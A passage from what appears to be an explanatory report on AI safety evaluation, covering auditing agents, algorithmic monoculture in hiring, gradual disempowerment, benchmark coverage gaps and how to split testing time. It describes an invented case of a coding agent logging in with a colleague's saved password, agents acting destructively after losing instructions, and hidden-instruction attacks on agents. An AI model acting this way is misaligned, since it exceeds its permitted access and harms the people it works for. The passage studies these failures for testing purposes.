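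These marks measure written promises, and companies may do more than they promise. Anthropic got 0%, although it says it had been using Petri to assess every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. SaferAI also gave Anthropic no credit for open-ended red teaming it had described in 2022, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the practice had continued. That seems fair, because in 2025 OpenAI dropped its commitment to search for "unknown unknowns", and outsiders could notice only because the commitment had been in writing.

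Companies promised slightly more about looking for new risks after release. Meta scored 63% on that criterion, G42 and Cohere each scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. Monitoring is valuable, but after release the product's users are the ones who run into the failure.

### From a strange transcript to a fixed test

A company might reasonably hesitate to promise open-ended testing, because its results are hard to reproduce and compare. If one team finds 12 strange behaviours in a model and another team finds five in a rival's model, the first model may be worse, or the first team may have been more inventive. A regulator would therefore struggle to set a limit on the number of strange behaviours.

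The research on auditing agents supports this objection. Gautam and colleagues measured how much their tool's scores depended on the tested model, the auditor and the judge. The effect was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge, on a scale where 1 would mean that a factor left no variation unexplained. (The three needn't add up to 1.) Replacing the auditor could also change how two models compared. The score from a single run on an ordinary model typically differed from the average of ten runs by 8.3 points out of 100, but for the average of nine runs the gap fell to 0.9.

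Small changes in what the auditor knows can also affect results. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that giving Petri's auditor a codebase sometimes reduced the amount of bad behaviour it drew out, whereas Kissane and colleagues saw no significant change when they supplied codebases along with other real material. Lim and Neo's three models would rank differently depending on which of the three behaviours a buyer cared about.

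Exploration doesn't have to produce a score, though the objection assumes it should. A team can explore first and then turn each finding into a fixed test. Microsoft did this with Bing Chat, using examples from the weekly sessions as the starting point for much larger sets of test questions. Anthropic has similarly used Petri to look for harmful behaviour by agents across a broad range of simulated workplaces, so that others can then measure similar failures. It has also connected Petri to a second tool, Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth.

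Suppose an auditor's transcript shows a coding agent using a colleague's saved password after its own access fails. (The case is invented, though Lim and Neo tested for something close to it.) The team would first run the same scenario 20 times to see whether the behaviour recurs. It would then change one detail at a time, such as the deadline or the wording of the error message, to find out what triggers it. Next, it would write an exact description of the failure: "the agent logs in with credentials that its user neither gave it nor told it to use".

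The team could write 200 scenarios from that definition, including some in which the user has given permission and the agent should log in. It would use the same auditor, judge and number of runs for every model, and publish these details with the results. Gautam and colleagues found ten runs enough for their comparisons. They also recommend reporting severe failures separately, because a good average can hide them. When they compared two models for use in Norway's public sector, which model was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk.

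Some findings shouldn't have to wait for the second stage. One clear case of an agent breaking into a real system is enough to justify restricting that agent, even if nobody can reproduce the break-in. A fixed test covers only a failure somebody has already found, and it loses value if developers train their models on its scenarios. So exploration has to continue after the test exists. A company can report its effort by stating how many hours people spent exploring, what access they had, how many transcripts they read, and how they chose them. Two companies could compare these reports even if they found different problems.

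## Harms that build up across many uses

A hiring tool can pass every test at one company and still do serious harm once competitors use it too. Suppose a tool that screens CVs wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants, mostly people who took a long break from work. The company can fill its vacancies from the other 95%, so it has little reason to complain, and a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. But if every company in her field uses the same tool, they will all reject her for the same reason.

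People who want evaluations to cover such harms argue that no test of a single system can reveal them. The harm depends on how many organisations use the system, how they respond to it and how it interacts with other systems, none of which is a property of the model.

### One error at ten firms

Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten firms. Firms that don't use the tool also wrongly reject 5% of these applicants, but their mistakes are independent of the tool's and of one another's.

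| Firms using the shared tool | Qualified people each firm wrongly rejects | Qualified people all ten firms wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | Practically none |
| Eight | 5,000 | 12 or 13 |
| Nine | 5,000 | 250 |
| Ten | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A tester at any one firm would measure the same 5% error in every row, but the last column depends on which other firms have bought the tool.

One firm deciding independently helps more here than a better tool would. If the vendor halved the error rate and all ten firms used the improved version, they would still shut out 2,500 people, ten times as many as when one firm decides for itself. The independent firm probably couldn't hire the other 4,750, but they would at least pass its first screening. The first row is too optimistic, though, because real employers' mistakes overlap. Many human recruiters also distrust career breaks, so the harm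 from the shared tool is only the increase over what applicants already faced.

When one system spreads through a market, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of planting a single crop. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring its effect on people by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share every system would fail if the failures were unrelated. For two firms with 5% error rates, unrelated failures would shut 0.25% of people out of both. If both firms use the invented tool, they shut out the same 5%, so the ratio is 20.

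*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for this pattern in commercial systems that classify text, images and speech, though not in hiring tools. It found cases that every available system got wrong, and improvements to individual systems rarely made such cases less common. Some of this overlap is inevitable, since a blurred photograph, for example, is hard for any system to classify.

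Monoculture can also hurt the firms themselves. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that every firm can have a reason to switch to a more accurate shared tool, yet all end up with worse hires than if they had kept their own methods. When firms rank applicants separately, one firm can spot a good candidate whom another missed.

### How much a test of one system can reveal

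Such harms do depend on the number of users, but that is the weakest reason to give up on testing. A vendor that tests its tool carefully can find the 5% error and notice that most of the people the tool rejects have a gap in their CVs. It also knows that it has sold the tool to nine of the ten firms, so it could predict most of the harm before any applicant suffered it. Prediction would be harder if the ten firms used products from different vendors, all built on the same underlying model, because no vendor would see the whole market.

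Institutions' responses are harder to predict. Of two firms using the same tool, one might keep its recruiters and have them check a sample of the rejections, while the other lays its recruiters off to save money. Only the first is likely to discover the error. A developer can ask its customers what they plan to do, but they may not know yet, or may change their minds after a good year with the tool.

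Interactions can change the tool's error rate too. Once applicants learn that software reads their CVs, they will ask chatbots to write CVs that score well, and the scores may stop predicting good work. Testers can simulate some of this by having one model write applications for another to judge.

So the argument is right about the outcome, but its claim about the causes is too strong. Testing one system can reveal a shared error that would shut people out of a market, but it can't show how many people that would affect.

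### Structural and accumulative risk

Harm can also arise when nobody misuses a technology and nothing malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call this structural risk. They thought that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents, as is usual, drew attention to the last step before a harm, such as a malicious act or a system failure. Their example of a longer causal chain is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen the war even though the trains ran as intended. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

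Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural risk by asking whether changing one person's behaviour would reduce it much. If it wouldn't, the situation resembles an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The hiring example fits fairly well, because a firm that stops using the tool out of conscience helps only the people it can employ and may lose money.

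Competitive pressure can also cause accidents that look ordinary. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

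It is hard to say whether that crash was structural, accidental or negligent, and most real failures are similarly mixed, so the structural category is of limited use for sorting risks. Although the crash had a structural cause, anyone who tested the car as Uber drove it, with the brake off, could have found the danger.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes that smaller disruptions from AI could accumulate into an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Each disruption would leave society a little less able to recover, until some trigger caused a collapse that it couldn't reverse. Most writers on AI have instead imagined a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

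Her scenario is set in 2040. Manipulation, surveillance and insecure household devices have worn away people's trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation gets in the way of repairs, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The trigger in this story is the kind of attack that companies already test for, so ordinary evaluations of hacking ability would help to prevent it. But they would probably underestimate the severity of the attack. An estimate based on today's society assumes that governments can cooperate and that people believe official announcements, and Kasirzadeh argues that earlier, lesser harms may have undermined both.

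Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly disruption spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic is weak evidence that a collapse would be irreversible, because most societies recovered from it, partly through the same connections that had spread the disruption. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the banking system. That seems sensible, but she leaves the choice of critical thresholds to later work, and without them the monitors won't know when to raise the alarm.

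### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a harm that needs no trigger. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy. Second, economies and governments depend on people's work, which protects people even where they can't vote, since a dictator still needs soldiers, who might refuse to shoot.

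AI could weaken both protections by doing the work people do now. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. If firms replace workers with AI, most people lose the wages that let them influence what the economy produces. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as already happens in some states that rely on oil revenue. Competition speeds this up because a firm or country that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

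One institution can't easily make up for the failure of another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, it would replace lost wages but leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably but have little say over anything important. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

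In this account, every AI system may do exactly what its operator wants, so a test for deception or disobedience would not detect a problem. The process would also never meet California's definition of a catastrophe, which requires a single incident.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they treat people as onlookers, whereas historically people have organised against technologies they disliked and have often changed how those technologies developed. This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But they say little about when resistance would succeed, and they need to explain this to support a forecast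 of permanent disempowerment. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially reassuring either, since he expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

Other critics think power would concentrate in a few people's hands instead of passing to machines. If AI systems reliably obey their owners, shareholders can let the systems run a company and still decide who gets the profits. Anybody who wants power has a strong reason to preserve that arrangement. Defenders of the theory reply that organisations that take the trouble to keep humans in charge will lose to those that don't.

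Much of this disagreement is about whether human control imposes a one-off cost on a company or slows its growth every year. A one-off cost of 1% leaves a company 1% behind its rival, which it can easily survive, but growing one percentage point more slowly every year leaves it about half its rival's size after 70 years. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and it may differ between industries. Even if the critics are right, most people would still lose their influence, which would be bad for them whether the winners were machines or shareholders.

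### Signs of lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. Their suggested measures include AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the share of popular content created by people, and the complexity of legislation, which indicates whether citizens can still understand it. Statisticians could start collecting some of these figures now, but none of them is easy to interpret. Most people found tax law incomprehensible long before AI, and a manager who approves every recommendation from a model would probably report that she makes the decisions herself.

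Another approach is to look for lost autonomy in conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the researchers, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. For example, a user might have a chatbot draft every message in a quarrel with their partner, then send the messages unchanged.

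Severe cases of potential disempowerment occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. The potential for disempowerment increased over the period studied. Users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others, which is another reason to distrust approval ratings as a measure of safety.

The method detects only the potential for harm, and it measures something narrower than the theory describes. A person could think for herself in every conversation and still lose her job, her bargaining power and her influence over the government. The study is useful evidence about individual autonomy, but a low rate would be only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment.

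### Three countries' young workers

Among systemic harms, researchers have gone furthest in measuring effects on employment, and the results from 2026 conflict. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

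Some of the conflict comes from comparing different measures. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees. One year 100 leave and it hires 100 replacements, 40 of them young. The next year 80 leave and it hires 80, only 20 of them young. Its hiring of young people has halved, but its headcount is still 1,000. The French result could therefore describe a real loss for school leavers and graduates that total employment figures would not show.

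The Canadian result raises a different problem, that of separating AI's effect from everything else that affects employers. All three studies compare occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could affect less. If hiring falls by 15% in the first group and 10% in the second, the studies attribute only the five-point gap to AI, since high interest rates or a weak economy could explain a fall that both groups share. But the gap can have other causes too. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for that. The same American team's 2025 study of payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, partly dealt with this by allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm, and still found a relative decline for young workers.

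Even a well-designed comparison of this kind can't measure the total effect. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which raises employment in the less exposed group and makes the gap larger than the actual loss of work. If enough people lose income and spend less, hiring will fall in both groups, and the gap will be smaller than the loss. The same difficulty affects most systemic harms, because the more widely a harm spreads, the harder it is to find an unaffected group to compare against.

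Another limitation is that exposure usually measures whether AI could help with the tasks in an occupation, not whether firms use it. For example, one firm that employs accountants may have bought AI tools while another has not. Better data on which firms use AI, and for what, would probably improve these studies more than larger samples would.

The evidence suggests that a general collapse in young people's employment is unlikely to have happened so far. A smaller shift away from hiring beginners is fairly likely in the United States and France, but AI's role in it is uncertain. Testing models could not have established any of this, though tests of their capabilities help researchers decide which occupations to watch.

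### Wider red teaming and field tests

To catch more of these harms, Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at two levels. At the micro level, testers attack the model, as most teams do now, and at the macro level they examine the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

At the hiring firm, a red team reviewing the training data might ask whether it included enough people who had taken career breaks. During design, the team would ask whether recruiters will come to rely too heavily on the score. During maintenance, it would check whether the tool's errors are shifting towards particular groups. Many organisations don't monitor this, even when they track technical performance closely. Before the firm retires the tool, somebody should ask whether any staff still know how to screen applicants without it.

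Most of these questions concern one firm, so a team could answer all of them well and still not know that nine competitors use the same tool. Majumdar and colleagues propose a way of sharing reports that comes closer to dealing with this. A central body would label each reported flaw with the model and type of harm involved, and organisations would subscribe to the labels that concern them. If one firm reported that the tool rejects people with career breaks, the other nine would hear about it and might realise that they all have the same problem.

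Majumdar and colleagues admit that their framework requires a lot of coordination, that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI, and that the software needed to trace risks between components does not yet exist. It is also unclear who would pay a red team to ask at the start of a project whether the company should abandon it.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls for more evaluation of what happens when people use AI. It distinguishes a system's immediate outputs (first-order effects) from the longer-term consequences of using it (second-order) and broader changes in society (third-order). Benchmarks measure only first-order effects. One example of the difference is a sepsis-detection tool from the health-records company Epic, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it (Knight First Amendment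 Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025).

Schwartz and colleagues recommend field testing for second-order effects, with hundreds or thousands of people using a system over several sessions, for days or weeks. Evaluators randomly assign people to conditions and study their behavior, as in the longer chatbot trials. Before the test, people whom the system will affect help decide what to look for. NIST's ARIA pilot used a simpler form of field testing.

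With the hiring tool, evaluators could give 200 recruiters a month of applications, half with the tool's scores and half without. They would learn whether recruiters still read low-scoring applicants' CVs, and whether they read fewer of them by the fourth week. But the test would not measure overlap between firms. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit, writing that even results from thousands of people "do not automatically ladder up to societal insights".

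To get closer to a societal result, researchers could run the trial on whole towns, with the tool used by no firms in some towns, half the firms in others, and all the firms in the rest. They would then compare how long qualified people stayed out of work. If the harm came from monoculture, it should rise sharply between the towns where half the firms use the tool and those where all do, whereas harm from an ordinary error would grow roughly in proportion to the share of firms using it. Such a trial would be difficult because 30 towns provide only 30 observations, however many applicants live in them, and competing firms would have to let researchers choose their software. Researchers could more easily study towns where the tool arrived at different times for unrelated reasons, such as the expiry of old software contracts.

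### Policy and resilience

One could reasonably question whether developers should evaluate these harms at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves concluded that structural risks often need coordinated action, such as shared norms and regulation, because no single company can remove the pressure that causes them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly places much of the management of gradual loss of control downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

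In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society's safety to depend mainly on making models behave safely or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They also expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, which would give institutions some time to adapt. But they warn that protecting existing arrangements for their own sake would sacrifice real benefits.

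Resilience is especially useful against harms that are hard to measure because it can work even when nobody has identified the cause. Unemployment insurance supports a young accountant whether she lost her job to AI or to high interest rates. A right to have a person review a rejected application would help people with career breaks before anyone discovered that the tool was biased against them. It would also help people rejected by other tools for reasons nobody has thought of.

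But governments still need measurements to decide how much resilience to pay for and whether it is working. For example, a right to human review is worthless if every firm's reviewer glances at the tool's score and agrees with it, and only someone who studies the reviews will find that out. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat resilience as a substitute for evidence, and their new research organisation plans to measure specific benefits and harms and to study disruption in the labour market. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about dependence on the state also applies to some forms of resilience, though more to a permanent income for everyone than to insurance between jobs.

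The disagreement is therefore mostly about who should evaluate these harms. A developer can't run a country's labour statistics, and it would be a poor judge of whether its own product had put people out of work. It would also make little sense to delay a model's release until the developer had measured its effect on employment, because that effect depends on years of decisions by other people.

Developers have information that others can't easily get about which occupations use their models, how often customers let a model decide without review, and how much of a market relies on the same system. If they published these figures by industry and region, with protection for individual customers, labour economists could replace estimates of exposure with data on use. The hiring tool's vendor could test for errors that would repeat at every firm and tell a regulator when most employers in one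 field had become its customers.

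## Dividing limited effort among targets

Even a team that wants to test for slow, systemic and unexpected harms has limited time before release. The more days it spends reading transcripts without a target, the fewer it has to test for scams that target bank customers' passcodes. Companies rarely publish how they divide this time, but several research teams have counted published tests and reports, which gives a rough idea of where the effort goes.

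### Where the tests are

Early tests dealt mostly with text, and often with offensive content. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 200 safety evaluations published from 2018 to December 2023. Of these, 95 dealt with toxic content or how AI systems portray groups of people. Only four dealt with audio, and none with video. Most examined a model's output on its own, and few examined how people use a model or how it affects society.

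Even the 95 covered their subject thinly. About 23% of them measured bias by checking whether a model associates men and women with different occupations. Researchers built two of the best-known tests of this kind, Winogender and Winobias, for the narrower problem of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers then reused them as general tests of bias, and people who tested image generators copied the idea. Reusing a test saves time when a release is near, so a team's choice of tests depends partly on what researchers found convenient to measure several years earlier.

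Newer tests still mostly look for known problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well people already understood the risk. Of these, 170 tested for known kinds of failure, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of a known kind, five drew on problems documented in other areas of machine learning, and two looked for failures that nobody had anticipated. The count covers only benchmarks, so it probably leaves out much of the exploratory testing that red teams and auditing agents do, but a developer that relies mainly on published benchmarks will do almost none.

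Gaps can also go unnoticed when there are many tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks. Nine mainly test groups of agents working together, seven mainly test an agent's memory, and six mainly test autonomy and human control. None mainly tests robustness, such as whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request.

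The seven memory benchmarks concentrate on attacks, such as planting false information for the agent to find. None of them tests one failure that can happen without an attacker. When a session grows too long for an agent to keep in full, the software summarises it, and the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". According to Li and colleagues, agents in real use have already taken destructive actions after losing instructions in this way.

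Developers also publish little about the social effects of their models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it didn't mention and 3 if it described an evaluation in enough detail for readers to understand it.

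Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64. These scores probably exaggerate the difference, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for these subjects, whereas a developer got a zero for every subject it left out. The largest gap was in working conditions, which only 8% of developers' reports mentioned. Outsiders can't easily fill that gap, since only the developers know whom they hired and on what terms.

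### The EU code and 194,955 questions

Such counts depend on how researchers match a question to a risk. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. They grouped the results under the code's four named risks. The last column below is limited to the questions that concern each risk most directly.

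| Risk in the code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Most direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on hacking ability |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31 on autonomy, self-reasoning or seeking power |

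Manipulation has by far the largest share of the questions, but this overstates how thoroughly developers test it, because most of those questions come from factual exams. The researchers counted a wrong answer in such an exam as a hallucination (a false statement presented as fact), and hallucination as a component of manipulation. Only 0.3% of all the questions concern persuasion or deception directly. Similarly, 813 of the 844 questions on loss of control are about alignment with human values, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories. No question tests whether a model can evade oversight, copy itself or do AI research.

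The six benchmarks therefore provide very little information about any of the four risks. Most of them are general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and developers have specialist tests for weapons and hacking, which this study left out, so the gap is not as alarming as it might seem. Prandi and colleagues conclude only that public benchmarks are not enough on their own.

Researchers can do much better by choosing benchmarks for the purpose. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped under the same four risks. It links each benchmark to a specific harm, then each harm to a legal category. A regulator would probably learn more about loss of control from a small collection like this than from 100,000 exam questions.

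### Whether one harm crowds out another

Some people who work on present harms, such as bias and job losses, argue that fear of human extinction takes attention and money away from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks this argument into premises and questions its causal claims. One premise is that talk of extinction increased hype and investment in AI. But ChatGPT's success could have caused the investment, which could in turn have led to the talk of extinction.

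Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

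Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, a possible sign of distraction, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. A larger experiment with 4,800 people then found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

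This is fairly good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people less concerned about another. But a reader can worry more about pandemics without worrying less about bias, whereas the time a tester spends on pandemics can't also be spent on bias. The experiments also measured ordinary people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines. The managers who decide what testers do have to consider laws, customers and lawsuits, and their priorities may shift over years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

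The way institutions set their agendas provides some evidence that risks compete for attention. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), negotiators of the EU code disagreed about whether it should concentrate on extreme risks or give other risks equal weight. The final version barely mentions fundamental rights except in connection with manipulation. Companies that sign the code must assess its four named risks whatever else they find, so the list probably steers effort towards those risks.

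Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact has also declined. Companies were writing safety frameworks about weapons and cyberattacks during the same years, so work on those risks may have crowded out the reporting, but people who worked for developers gave the researchers other explanations. One said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. The study excluded tests for biological weapons and similar risks, so it can't show whether those tests displaced others.

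A falling share of effort doesn't prove crowding out either. Suppose a company has five people testing for bias and hires ten more to test for biological weapons. Bias now gets only a third of the testing staff, but just as many people are working on it. Crowding out would mean that the company had moved some of the five to weapons, or would otherwise have hired more people to work on bias. To find out, researchers would need to know how many hours companies spent on each subject over several years. Ideally they would compare companies that had come under a new duty to test for weapons with companies that hadn't. Without such figures, crowding out within testing teams is plausible but unproven.

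### Sixty days and two targets

As a simple model of how a single team could divide its time, suppose the company that sells the AI phone assistant has 60 days for testing. It can test for the passcode scam, which is a stated harm, or do open-ended testing for failures it hasn't thought of.

Let *p* be the chance that a failure exists and *L* the loss it would cause, in millions of dollars. Assume that each day's work has the same chance of finding the failure if it exists and is still undiscovered, and that finding it prevents the loss. The expected value of spending *d* days is then

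*pL*(1 − e^(−*d*/*k*))

where *k* represents how hard the failure is to find. After *k* days, the team has a 63% chance of having found a failure that exists. The figures below are invented.

| Target | *p* | *L* | *k* | Value of the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passcode scam | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | about $300,000 |
| Open-ended search | 0.1 | 50 | 50 | about $100,000 |

The team should start with the scam, even though the unknown failure has the larger expected loss ($5 million compared with $3 million). The next day of work on a target is worth (*pL*/*k*)e^(−*d*/*k*), which starts three times higher for the scam because the scam is much easier to find.

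The value of another day on the scam then falls quickly. If 11 days of testing find nothing, the chance that the weakness exists drops from 30% to about 12%. Estimated before testing begins, the twelfth day on the scam is worth about $100,000, the same as the first day of open-ended search, so the first 11 days should all go to the scam.

After that, the team should divide its time so that one more day would be worth the same on either target. With 60 days, that means about 19 on the scam and 41 on the search, at which point another day on either is worth about $44,000. The search starts second but gets most of the time because the value of each added day falls more slowly.

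The result depends heavily on *p* and *L* for the unknown failure. If *p* is 0.02 instead of 0.1, the first 27 days go to the scam and the 60 days split into about 33 and 27. Reducing *L* from 50 to 10 would have the same effect, because only the product of *p* and *L* matters. If *L* were 500, the search would get all 60 days. Two people could therefore agree about every test result so far and still divide the time very differently because they imagine different unknown failures.

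Nobody can look up these numbers for a failure that no one has thought of. Evaluators can roughly estimate *p* from past surprises in similar products, but those surprises are a poor guide to the worst possible loss, especially for a product that can do things its predecessors couldn't.

The plan should also change as results come in. If the testers get the assistant to ask for a passcode on the third day, and the developers fix the problem, most of the other 16 days can go to the search. The team should keep a day or two to check the fix.

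### Simpler rules

Few teams will estimate six numbers before they start testing. To show how much they would lose by following a simpler rule, the table gives the expected value, in millions of dollars, of several ways to divide the 60 days.

| Rule | Days on the scam | Days on the search | Value if the search's *p* is 0.1 | Value if it is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split for *p* = 0.1 | 19 | 41 | 5.35 | 3.11 |
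| Best split for *p* = 0.02 | 33 | 27 | 4.98 | 3.31 |
| Half on each | 30 | 30 | 5.11 | 3.30 |
| A fifth reserved for the search | 48 | 12 | 4.04 | 3.19 |
| Everything on the scam | 60 | 0 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Everything on the search | 0 | 60 | 3.49 | 0.70 |

A team that gets *p* wrong by a factor of five loses only 6% or 7% of the value it could have had. A team that puts all its time into one target can lose far more. In this example, splitting time evenly is a good choice for a team with no idea which *p* is right, because it gets at least 95% of the best value in both cases.

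A fixed reserve for exploration therefore makes sense when nobody can estimate *p*. It also protects open-ended testing when a schedule slips, because managers can easily cut work when nobody can say what it would have found. The example doesn't show that half is the right reserve in general. If the company had thirty stated harms to test instead of one, the search should get a smaller share.

Risk managers usually rank harms by severity multiplied by likelihood. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks measure risk this way. That would be an improvement, since only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones. They also suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often people make such requests.

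For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, such requests made up 0.05% and 5.93% of the total. In a million queries, the model would therefore answer about 11 requests about self-harm and 9,000 about sexual content. The two would deserve equal priority if an answer about self-harm were about 800 times as harmful on average. It might be, so evaluators have to judge severity as well as measure frequency.

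Multiplying severity by likelihood leaves out how hard a failure is to find. In the phone company's case, the unknown failure ranks first, so a team that followed the ranking strictly would spend all 60 days on the search. That is the worst choice in the table if *p* is 0.02. Dividing the days in proportion to the scores works much better. The team would spend 22.5 days on the scam and 37.5 on the search, and get more than 99% of the best value when *p* is 0.1.

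Severity scores also depend on whom you ask and how. When the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* each chose the three risks that concerned them most, no risk was chosen by more than 26.8% of them. The risk of overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 by this measure but 20th by severity rating. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, so part of the difference may come from who answered.

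Another simple rule is to give every harm on the list a minimum amount of time, because a good result on one target can be poor evidence about another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks and found that the four rankings agreed no more than random ones would. Grok 4.20 ranked last at refusing harmful tasks but first at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in its data. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the best at refusing harmful tasks, yet on one benchmark every attack with hidden instructions succeeded against it. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even though some of the tests used only 50 cases per model.

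Minimum coverage can easily be too thin to be useful. Two days on each of 30 harms would use the entire 60-day budget. If every failure were as hard to find as the scam, testers would have only an 18% chance of finding each one. A shorter minimum is better suited to blatant failures, which testers can often find in a few hours. The company could give each of the 30 harms half a day, set aside a fixed share of the remaining 45 days for open-ended testing, and spend the rest wherever another day seems most valuable.

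### Building the list with hazard analysis

All of these rules work better with a good list of harms. Safety engineers have several systematic ways to build one. A method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suits AI products well because it doesn't assume that an accident requires a broken part. Accidents can also happen when every part works as its designers intended but the parts interact badly. The method has four steps:

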